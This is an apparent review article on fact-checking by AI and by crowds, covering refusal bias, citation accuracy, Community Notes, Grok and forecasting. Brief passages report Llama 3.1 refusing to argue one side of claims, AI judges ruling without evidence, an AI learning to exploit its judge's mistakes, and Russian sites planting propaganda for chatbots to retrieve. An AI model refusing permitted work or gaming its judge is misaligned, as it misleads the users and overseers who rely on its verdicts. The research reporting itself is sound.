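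An AI's safeguards can also skew the search. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 refused to write text supporting claims that might be harmful, but readily wrote text against them. Prompting the model to favor one side changed about half of the documents the system found. But the final verdicts shifted by only 0–4%, so a skewed search may affect verdicts less than expected.

A careless checker may rate a claim false just because no source mentions it. If no source mentions that a village had a mill in 1850, for example, the right verdict is "not enough evidence". *LLMpedia* (2026) reports that this mistake inflates the number of claims rated false, and prevents it by requiring a source to state something incompatible with a claim before the claim is rated false. The mistake mainly affects obscure true claims, because a checker that rates an obscure false claim "false" is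 right by luck.

Models may also tend to judge claims false because they are being checked. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), researchers removed telltale words from written justifications and gave them to an unusual type of language model. It reached the right verdict on 73% of false claims but only 17% of true ones. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an AI judge received only evidence about other claims, so it should have declined to give a verdict. It still ruled on 43 of 300 claims, calling 32 false and 11 true, and only 27 of those verdicts were correct. This doesn't prove a bias, since more of the claims may have been false.

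### Tracing a claim to its source

Source tracing means following a claim back to where it first appeared. Suppose a post says that coffee halves the risk of dementia and links to a newspaper article, which quotes a press release, which describes an experiment on mice. The last step is to check whether the original source supports the claim as people now repeat it, and in this case it doesn't.

Software can do part of the work of checking sources in AI-written text. The system in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) pairs each claim in a report with its citation, fetches the cited page and scores how well the two match. It doesn't check the page's own sources, so a claim that repeats a rumor is fully supported by a page that repeats the same rumor.

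Source tracing therefore measures whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. It passes false claims if the original source was wrong. It also fails true claims if the source has disappeared, the writer linked to the wrong page, or the claim comes from an eyewitness who published nothing.

### Early experiments with ChatGPT

The best-known experiment on AI fact-checks, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, used GPT-3.5, the model behind an early version of ChatGPT. The researchers showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines. They sorted ChatGPT's written answers into three verdicts:

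| | "True" | Unsure | "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT is an excellent checker if judged only on false headlines. But people who saw its answers were no better than a control group at telling true headlines from false ones. Their discernment was 4.5 points lower, which was not a significant difference. Fact-checks by people raised discernment by 18 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines. ChatGPT had rated true headlines as true only three times.

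ChatGPT's mistakes misled readers, whose belief fell by 13 points in true headlines that it called false and rose by 9 points in false headlines that it was unsure about. When unsure, ChatGPT often wrote that a story was possible but that it had no information about it, and readers may have taken this to mean that the story was plausible. They would usually have been right, because 13 of the 15 headlines it was unsure about were true. The fall in belief is based on only four headlines and the rise on only two, so their exact sizes are not very informative.

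Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested whether ChatGPT's explanations help people more than reading sources does. They gave 80 people claims that others had written to be hard to check, on topics in Wikipedia. Some participants read ChatGPT's explanation of why a claim was true or false, and others read the ten most relevant passages from Wikipedia. ChatGPT, which had the same passages, was right about 78% of the claims.

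| Help | Accuracy on all claims | Where ChatGPT was right | Where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |

ChatGPT's explanations raised people's accuracy by 26 points when they were right and lowered it by 14 when they were wrong, so they help on balance if more than 35% of them are right. The two figures come from different claims, and the ones ChatGPT got wrong were probably harder for people too. The passages raised accuracy about as much as the explanations did overall, without the same danger when ChatGPT was wrong. But they took two and a half minutes per claim to read, while an explanation took one.

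Si and colleagues also showed some people ChatGPT's case for each claim next to its case against it, like a one-round debate. These people were less likely to be misled by ChatGPT, but overall they were no more accurate than people who read the passages.

### Checkers that search the web

An AI that can look things up should be better at confirming recent news. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, the newest from early 2025, on more than 6,000 claims. The models had to reproduce PolitiFact's six-level ratings, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Standard models working from memory scored about 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and models trained to reason at length did little better. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.5, but Google's Gemini models rarely cited any page and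 did worse with search than without it.

When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best score was 0.90. But the summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, so this mainly shows that a model can find an existing fact-check and repeat its conclusion. GPT-4o with search often did the same, linking to PolitiFact's article about the claim in 46% of its answers. No such article exists for an hour-old rumor, and nobody will write one for many true claims.

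More recent models do change people's minds for the better. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 Americans in total. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, before and after questioning a chatbot about each one. The chatbot used GPT-5.1 with live web search. The table shows the average change in trust.

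| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | "False" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | "False" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | "True" | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | "Unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |

For true headlines, a wrong verdict did about as much harm as a right one did good, so the chatbot had to be right about 50% of the time to break even. For false headlines, it had to be right only 37% of the time in one experiment and 24% in the other. People seem to have kept some of their doubts when the chatbot called a false story true, but readily stopped believing a true story when it called it false. Since the chatbot's mistakes did more harm on true headlines, its accuracy on those matters most. It correctly identified 80–91% of them, compared with 15% for ChatGPT in the older experiment,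 a difference He and colleagues point to in comparing the two studies.

He and colleagues gave each chatbot a left-wing or right-wing slant, but this made little difference to how far people followed it. A larger limitation is that all the false headlines came from fact-checking websites, and the chatbots had instructions to cite such websites where possible. They might do worse on claims nobody has checked yet. The experiment also had no group that rated the headlines twice without a fact-check, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the headline again.

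These benefits may last only while people are using the tool. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI weakened false beliefs but built no lasting skill at telling true from false.

### Why a good checker can hurt true claims

In most of these experiments, half of the claims were false. Suppose instead that only 20 of 100 claims are false, and that a checker correctly identifies 95% of the false claims and 80% of the true ones. It would flag 19 false claims and 16 true ones, so 16 of its 35 warnings would be wrong.

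Because there are four times as many true claims as false ones, wrongly flagging 20% of the true claims produces almost as many warnings as correctly flagging 95% of the false ones. As the share of true claims rises, the checker gives more wrong warnings and fewer correct ones, even though its accuracy on each kind of claim stays the same.

The table shows how this affects beliefs, assuming that each warning lowers belief in a claim by 10 points and each confirmation raises it by 10, whether the checker is right or wrong.

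| False claims per 100 | Share of warnings that are right | Net effect per claim, warnings only | Net effect per claim, warnings and confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | +3.8 | +7.5 |
| 20 | 54% | +0.3 | +6.6 |
| 5 | 20% | −1.4 | +6.2 |

If fewer than about 17% of claims are false, the warnings alone do more harm than good. Discernment would not reveal this because it rises by 7.5 points in every row, with the warnings lowering belief in false claims by 9.5 points on average and in true claims by 2. An experiment with equal numbers of true and false headlines could therefore make a tool look successful even if it makes beliefs less accurate in ordinary use. Some wrong warnings may still be worth accepting when the false claims are dangerous.

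Confirmations account for most of the difference because they show readers the checker's correct verdicts on true claims. Out of 100 claims, 20 of them false, the checker correctly confirms 64 true claims and wrongly confirms only one false claim. If it shows only warnings, readers never see those 64 correct verdicts.

The mix of true and false claims also depends on whether a tool checks everything or only what people ask about. Wack and Warren examined posts on X that users asked Grok, X's chatbot, to verify in early 2026. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok rated true or false, it rated 51.4% true. Grok makes mistakes, but if this figure is roughly right, a tool that checks claims on request is closer to the top row of the table than one that scans a mostly true news feed.

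### Whether links make people believe more

A link lets readers check an answer without relying on the AI's verdict, but they may trust the answer just because the link is there. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above some search results. Adding references increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Broken, invented or otherwise invalid references increased both as much as valid ones did.

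In the same experiment, colored highlighting that showed how confident the AI was in parts of its answer lowered readers' trust, even when it marked some passages as highly certain. Readers apparently took any mention of uncertainty as a warning about the whole answer, which is a poor way to tell its true parts from its false ones.

A smaller experiment found that readers can notice some bad links. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask ChatGPT anything they liked. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, but random ones raised it less than relevant ones, and five raised it no more than one did. A random web address about a different subject may be easier to recognize as wrong than the invalid references that Li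 and Aral used.

Participants checked the citations of only 193 out of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%, although 42% of participants checked at least once. This may overstate how often they read a source, because a check could be just holding the mouse over a citation to see its address. People who checked trusted the answers less, but they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

When readers check so few links, links raise belief in false answers almost as much as in true ones. Suppose a link adds 10 points to belief in any answer, but adds nothing if the reader opens it and sees that it doesn't support the answer. Suppose also that links support all true answers and no false ones. If readers open one link in ten, the average gain is 10 points for true answers (*a*) and 9 for false ones (*b*), and the break-even share is 47%. If they open half of the links, *b* falls to 5 and the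 break-even share to 33%.

### How often links support the answer

Unlike in the example above, links often fail to support true answers too. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) audited 55,393 searches on trending topics in March and April 2026 and compared 98,020 claims in the overviews with the pages they cited. About 11% of the claims lacked support or contradicted their sources, according to a summary by the researchers' university (WashU, 2026). The cited websites were more credible on average than those in Google's ordinary results, so the problem was not a lack of good sources.

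A test by the AI company Oumi gave a much worse result. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Oumi ran 4,326 searches before and after Google upgraded AI Overviews to its Gemini 3 model. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. Google called the test flawed, partly because the questions contained errors and were unlike what people normally search for. Oumi also relied on its own AI to check the sources. Its deliberately difficult questions and its standard of full support may explain much of the gap between 56% and the audit's 11%.

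If Oumi's figures are right, a careful reader could be worse off than a trusting one. Out of 100 answers, 91 are correct, but the links do not fully support 51 of those. A reader who believed only fully supported answers would reject 51 correct answers to avoid at most 9 wrong ones. It would be more sensible to treat a failed link as a reason to look for a better source. Oumi's published results do not include how often links appear to support wrong answers, which is also needed to calculate whether source tracing gives truth an advantage.

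Results for other systems vary widely. *DeepTRACE* (August 2025) found that 40–68% of citations by three AI search engines were accurate. Deep research agents, which search repeatedly and then write long reports, have sometimes done better. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one test in which accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tests used different questions and standards, so they don't establish a general accuracy rate.

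### Labels that cover only some content

A checker's labels on some items also change what people think of the rest. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that warnings on some false headlines made unlabeled headlines seem more accurate, which researchers call the *implied truth effect*. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain to participants how the labeling works.

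Extra trust in unlabeled items is reasonable if the checker has examined everything. In the example with 20 false claims in 100, the checker would leave 65 claims unflagged, and 64 of those would be true. But if it had time to check only ten claims chosen at random, about 81% of the unflagged claims would be true, barely more than the original 80%. Readers would then be wrong to take a missing warning as a sign of approval. A separate "not checked" label might prevent this mistake.

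*Provenance labels* describe where content came from or how it was made. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a British experiment in which people rated the same news article as less accurate when it was labeled as produced with AI's help. Such a label favors truth only to the extent that AI-made content is false more often than other content. If it isn't, the label lowers belief in true and false articles alike.

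Labels that show how much of a text has been verified seem more promising than labels that only say AI wrote it. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) compared a plain "AI-generated" banner with a sidebar showing how much of a text someone had verified. With the sidebar, average ratings were 8.08 for verified text and 3.93 for fabricated text, a larger gap than with the banner. People trusted true text more and false text less than they did with the banner. This advantage depends on the sidebar being accurate, and building a system that reliably measures how much of a text is true would require solving most of the fact-checking problem.

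For photos and videos, *content credentials* attach a cryptographic signature to a file and record how someone created and edited it. A valid signature makes it hard to pass off a generated image as a photograph. But *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) points out that it doesn't show that the event in the picture happened, so a staged photograph can have valid credentials. A genuine photograph can also lose its credentials when someone copies or uploads it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) therefore recommends credentials mainly to raise confidence in important material, such as official announcements and election information, and accepts that much of the internet will remain unauthenticated.

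## Deployed systems: crowd notes and chatbot fact-checks

In the experiments above, researchers decided which claims people saw and usually which side an AI argued for. On a social network, users choose what to question, volunteers choose what to correct, and the company's rules determine what everyone else sees. X, formerly Twitter, is the best-documented case. It publishes the data and code behind Community Notes, its crowd-sourced fact-checking system, and lets users question its chatbot, Grok, in public.

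### How Community Notes chooses a note

Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading and rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. In the early pilot, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", a rule that a large group of like-minded people could exploit. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the replacement, which selects notes that appeal to people who usually disagree with each other.

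The algorithm predicts every rating, on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), with this formula:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the general tendency to call notes helpful, *i*ᵤ is the leniency of rater *u*, and *i*ₙ is the helpfulness of note *n*. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint score by the note's, which raises the prediction when the two scores have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. The algorithm finds the scores that best reproduce the ratings people have given, without any data on their politics. The resulting rater scores closely match political leaning, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning raters above it.

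X shows a note only if its helpfulness, *i*ₙ, is at least 0.40. Suppose that *μ* is 0.4, that all raters are equally lenient (*i*ᵤ = 0), and that left-leaning raters have a viewpoint score of −1 and right-leaning raters +1. Two invented notes then receive 100 ratings each:

| | "Helpful" ratings from the left | "Helpful" ratings from the right | Total | Viewpoint *f*ₙ | Helpfulness *i*ₙ | Shown? |
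|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 0 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.1 | No |
| Bridging note | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 90% | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

The old rule would have shown both notes. The new rule attributes most of the partisan note's success to its viewpoint and gives it a helpfulness of only 0.1. The predicted rating is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for raters on the right and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for those on the left. The bridging note gets a helpfulness of 0.5, so its predicted rating is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 for everyone.

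The real calculation also penalizes large helpfulness scores five times as heavily as large viewpoint scores. It therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible, and the helpfulness score of a note with few ratings stays near zero even if they are all good. X has since added further conditions. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), one is that a note's viewpoint score must be between −0.5 and 0.5.

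### Agreement as a stand-in for truth

The algorithm relies on the assumption that people tend to reject notes that embarrass their own side, so a note they accept anyway probably has good evidence behind it. The algorithm does not check facts itself, but each camp acts as a check on the other, much as opposed parties do in Milgrom and Roberts's theory.

Suppose every note suits one camp and not the other. The camp it suits approves 90% of true notes and 80% of false ones, while the other camp approves 50% of true notes and 10% of false ones. Approval from the camp a note suits is almost no evidence that the note is true. But if the camps judge independently, both approve 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of true notes and 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of false ones. If half of the proposed notes are true, 85% of those shown will be true, but 55% of the true notes will stay hidden.

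Agreement between camps fails as a guide to accuracy when both believe the same falsehood. Wojcik and colleagues warned that large groups may rate a misleading note as helpful because it fits what they already believe, and that nothing guarantees that a note is accurate. Agreement also fails as a guide when one camp rejects a true note. Wojcik and colleagues feared that in an extreme case the system might work only on trivial subjects, although they had seen it produce good notes on contentious political and health topics.

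The algorithm also places everyone on a single line from one viewpoint to the other. If left and right in the United States share a mistaken idea about India, the objections of Indian raters may not register as a separate viewpoint. The 2022 version ignored raters whose early ratings matched the provisional result less than 66% of the time. This removed careless and malicious raters, but it could have removed someone who was often right when most people were wrong.

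One party can receive more notes than the other even when notes require agreement across viewpoints. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* reports that notes with such agreement flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. Biased raters probably don't explain the gap, since the notes needed support from both sides, but volunteers chose which posts to examine, and that may have affected the result.

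### Whether warnings land on false posts

Nobody has a list of which posts on X are true, so any estimate of the notes' accuracy needs a substitute for one. Wack and Warren compared the notes with Grok's verdicts on posts that users had asked it to check.

| | Posts Grok judged true | Posts Grok judged false |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wrote a warning note | 10.0% | 25.4% |
| X displayed a warning, if someone had written one | 15.5% | 27.5% |
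| X displayed a warning, out of all posts | 1.6% | 7.0% |

Volunteers were 2.5 times as likely to write a warning on a post that Grok judged false, and once a warning existed, X was 1.8 times as likely to display one. So the rating stage seems to add to the advantage truth gets from the volunteers' choice of posts. Together, these figures imply that about 80% of the posts with a displayed warning were ones Grok judged false. Some of the other warnings may also have been fair, because 37% of them criticized a post's framing or details without disputing its main claim. Grok also makes mistakes, and if they are random, the warnings are more accurate than these figures suggest.

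*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied posts on X from spring 2025 and found that only 18.8% of the notes volunteers wrote on them ever became visible. Even when Grok judged a post false and a volunteer had written a warning note, X displayed no such note in 72.5% of cases. This is a rough estimate of how often useful notes go unseen, since some of the hidden notes were probably bad.

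X's rules also prevent it from displaying any note that says a post is *not* misleading. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts Wack and Warren studied, and 60.6% of the ratings on them were "helpful", compared with 50.0% for warnings. X says it plans to make these notes eligible for display. The example in the previous section showed that a tool that only warns can do more harm than good when most posts are true. Community Notes probably does little direct harm because few true posts receive a warning, but it doesn't help readers who wrongly doubt a true post.

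### Effects on belief and sharing

The best evidence that notes change behavior comes from randomized experiments by Wojcik and colleagues. In a survey, Twitter users who saw a potentially misleading post with a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's claim than those who saw the post alone. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. On Twitter itself, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts.

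These results show that notes work, but they don't show that notes favor truth. Like the DebunkBot study, the survey mostly measured *a*, since volunteers had already marked the posts as potentially misleading. It also found no significant change in how accurate people rated the posts. Wojcik and colleagues suspect some readers accept that a claim is wrong but still feel the post expresses a larger truth.

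Later studies could not use random assignment, and their results appear to disagree. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) analyzed 40,078 posts from 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. It compared each post that received a note with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of similar posts that had spread in the same way up to that point, and found that posts spread less after a note appeared. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) compared misleading posts before and after X expanded the program, and found no significant effect on likes or retweets.

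Both can be right if notes arrive late and on few posts. Suppose a note reduces later sharing by 30%, but 70% of a post's sharing happens before the note appears. The post's total sharing then falls by only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If 7% of false posts get a note, total sharing of false posts falls by about 0.6%, which a before-and-after comparison could easily miss.

Crowd notes take a long time to appear. In Bobek and colleagues' data, the median time from a post to its first visible note was 21 hours. In Wack and Warren's data from early 2026, the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok about the post. Only 5.7% of the posts that eventually displayed a note had one when someone first asked Grok about them.

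A synthetic control cannot fully establish cause either. If a newspaper debunks a rumor, the article may lead raters to agree quickly on a note and also lead users to stop sharing the rumor. The method would then attribute some of the newspaper's effect to the note.

### Notes written by AI

AI could reduce the delay by writing notes faster than volunteers. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting both people and AI write notes while only people rate them. X began allowing AI writers in September 2025. Their share of the notes rated helpful rose from an average of 11% in December to about 18% in early January, according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* By September 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) credited AI writers with supporting 86% growth in the notes shown on X. Most of their successful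 notes were on posts where no person had proposed a note.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer that searches the web and X for evidence and decides whether there is enough to justify a note. From November 2025 to January 2026 it published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
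| Share that X displayed | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Share that raters rejected as not helpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Average helpfulness score, all raters | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Average helpfulness score, same raters for every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

X displayed fewer of the AI's notes, but the AI started at a disadvantage. It could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so most of the human notes were posted earlier and collected more ratings. The algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero, so Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI's notes then scored significantly higher than the human notes (*p* = 0.010), but the difference in how many would have qualified for display was not significant.

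On a 100-point scale, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI's notes about 10 points higher than human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 1 point higher. A system that requires support from both left- and right-leaning raters therefore gains less from these notes than their average rating suggests.

Raters tended to describe the AI's notes as more neutral and better sourced, but their ratings don't show that the notes were more accurate. The difference between ratings and accuracy will matter more if developers use ratings to train AI writers, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* proposes. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, an AI trained to satisfy a judge learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Raters from two opposed camps should be harder to exploit than one judge, but an AI could still learn to leave out any fact that would annoy either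 camp.

### Asking Grok about a post

Users on X can also ask a chatbot for a fact-check instead of waiting for a community note. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, on X between February and September 2025. In Wack and Warren's later sample, Grok typically answered within a minute. But Bobek and colleagues found that the median reply by Grok had only 44 views and no likes, whereas a successful community note appears under the post for everyone who views it.

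Researchers have mostly judged these answers by whether they agree with professional fact-checkers or with another bot:

| Comparison | Posts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's replies on X and fact-checkers | 100 | 54.5% |
| Perplexity's replies on X and fact-checkers | 100 | 57.7% |
| Fact-checkers with one another | 100 | 64.0% |
| Grok-3 and fact-checkers, updated study | 188 | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers with one another, updated study | 188 | 59.3% |

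In the original sample, both bots agreed with the professionals significantly less often than the professionals agreed with each other. The gap almost disappears in the updated figures, which Wack and Warren cite. The version of Grok may be part of the reason, since Renault and colleagues had already found that versions available to developers did better than the bot on X. A more basic problem is that the professionals agreed with each other on only about six posts in ten, so a bot that disagrees with one of them may still be right.

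Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating 52.6% of the time, opposite ratings (one true and one false) 13.6% of the time, and mildly different ratings the rest of the time. Wack and Warren found much higher agreement when they looked only at Grok's clear verdicts. Among claims that Perplexity could resolve, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. This makes it unlikely that Grok confirms or denies everything, but two bots that use the same web pages can make the same mistakes.

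Grok gave a mixed verdict on 20% of the posts it answered. Perplexity checked a sample of these and could resolve 167 claims, of which it judged 100 accurate. Grok's mixed verdicts may therefore have gone somewhat more often to true posts than to false ones, a milder form of the bias in the early ChatGPT experiment. Only 30% of Grok's answers named or linked to a source, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 10% offered no evidence.

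Quick answers also come when the least evidence is available. *Do Androids Dream of Corrective Tweets?*, an observational study, found that Grok's accuracy was lowest when a piece of misinformation first appeared and improved as experts commented. Publishing a correction doesn't always fix the answers. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact questioned chatbots before and after it debunked AI-generated images of Earth. Afterward, Grok and one Gemini model used the fact-check to answer correctly, but two other Gemini models still answered incorrectly.

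### Partisan use and trust

Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties questioned posts by Republicans more often than posts by Democrats, and both bots rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often. Because users chose which posts to check, these results don't show how accurate each party's posts are on average.

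In a separate survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Democrats and Republicans responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but not to those they knew came from Perplexity. A reader who discounts a fact-checker because of its name will ignore its correct verdicts as well as its mistakes, so this kind of distrust reduces a tool's influence without making it favor truth more.

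Grok may also have drawn people away from Community Notes. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used the three months before Grok's launch on X to project how the program would have developed without it. The numbers of requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection in the three months after the launch, but anything else that changed on X at the same time could have contributed. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more questions to Grok were neither more nor less likely to get a visible note. Their comparison between posts could not detect volunteers leaving the program altogether, so the two results are compatible.

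### Audits of news answers

People also ask chatbots about the news directly. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to the EBU's summary (2025), 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Attribution was missing, misleading or incorrect in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

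The 45% figure covers answers with any significant problem, not just false statements. Poor sourcing was the most common fault. In their full report, the EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers and in fewer than 25% for each of the other assistants. The journalists also had a stake in the results, since the assistants use and sometimes misquote their employers' work. On questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37%, according to the trade body ASIS International.

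Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports more favorable results from a February 2026 test, in which researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about the day's news, in six regions and languages. Many of the chatbots answered over 90% of multiple-choice questions correctly, though they did worse in Hindi. But accuracy dropped sharply when a question contained a slightly false assumption. People who have just read a false story tend to ask such questions, for example why a minister resigned when in fact she did not. For them, *q*, the share of answers on the side of the truth, may be much lower than 90%.

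### False content planted for chatbots

A chatbot that searches the web also depends on what others have published there. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Researchers at the American Sunlight Project suspect that its real audience is chatbots, and call the tactic "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. Copying one false story to many sites could make it look as if several independent sources confirmed it. Checking whether each citation supports the answer would not reveal the copying.

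Estimates of how often chatbots repeat disinformation vary widely. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. The Australian university UTS (2025) reports an academic test of 13 prompts on four chatbots, in which 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites. The two tests used different questions, and both covered few claims.

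Results from 2026 are also mixed. In January, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 leading chatbots on ten false claims about controversial news of all kinds, and the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on recent false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots did better than expected, according to the headline. Both audits used only false claims, so they don't show how often the chatbots wrongly reject true ones.

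Researchers also can't easily tell whether planting the content changed chatbots' answers. A chatbot may cite a Pravda site for a story it would have found on a Russian state news site anyway, or repeat a claim it learned in training and then find a page that matches it. To measure the effect of the planted pages, researchers would have to ask the same chatbot the same questions with and without those pages in its search results.

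## Track records: forecasts that events can prove wrong

Fact-checks and community notes depend on people or AI systems to decide what is true, and even professional fact-checkers often disagree. A forecast is easier to grade because the event shows whether it was right. A forecaster who convinces everyone that a law will pass still gets a bad score if it doesn't pass, whereas a debater can win by convincing the judge. Forecasting therefore provides feedback that most arguments lack, as long as people agree beforehand on exactly what counts as the law passing.

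### Why exaggeration costs points

Rahman and colleagues graded their judges with the Brier score, which is the square of the forecaster's error, averaged over questions, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes that a law has a 70% chance of passing. If she says 70%, she will score 0.3² = 0.09 if it passes and 0.7² = 0.49 if it fails, so her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90%, the two scores become 0.01 and 0.81, and her expected score rises to 0.25, the same as if she had said 50%.

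In general, a forecaster who believes *y* and says *x* expects a score of:

*y*(1 − *y*) + (*x* − *y*)²

The first part depends only on how uncertain the event is. The second is the penalty for misstating one's belief, and it is zero only when *x* equals *y*. This makes the rule a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating their real probability. Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. If the score were the plain difference between the forecast and the outcome, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%, so she would do better by claiming to be certain.

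An honest forecaster may not be *calibrated*, since the events she calls 70% likely may happen more or less often than that. A calibrated forecaster can also be of little use. If it rains on 30 days out of 100, someone who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. Another forecaster might say 90% on 20 of those days, of which 18 are rainy, and 15% on the other 80, of which 12 are rainy. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she scores 0.12 because her forecasts distinguish days when rain is likely from days when it is not.

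Calibration can give a forecaster a truth advantage. Suppose readers start at 50% and adopt whatever probability she states, and that half of her forecasts are 60% and half are 90%. If she is calibrated, the 60% forecasts move readers 10 points and favor the correct outcome 60% of the time, while the 90% forecasts move them 40 points and favor it 90% of the time. On average, she moves readers 28 points when she is right (*a*) and 16 points when she is wrong (*b*), because she moves them furthest when she is most likely to be right. If she said 90% every time, *a* and *b* would both be 40 and the advantage would disappear.

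Readers need many results to notice such exaggeration. If each event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 90% has a 70% chance of outscoring one who says 70% on a single question. The first forecaster's chance of being ahead falls to 15% after ten unrelated questions and to 4% after fifty.

### AI systems and superforecasters

*Superforecasters*, people with exceptionally good forecasting records, are a demanding standard for AI. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

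*AIA Forecaster* (2025) claims that its system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasting ability. ForecastBench asks about events that have not happened yet, so, as Epoch AI notes, an AI cannot have learned the answers in training, as it might have if tested on past events. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from forecasting websites and prediction markets, and a program generates the other half from databases of things such as share prices and armed conflicts. The paper also presents a new test made from 1,610 prediction-market questions.

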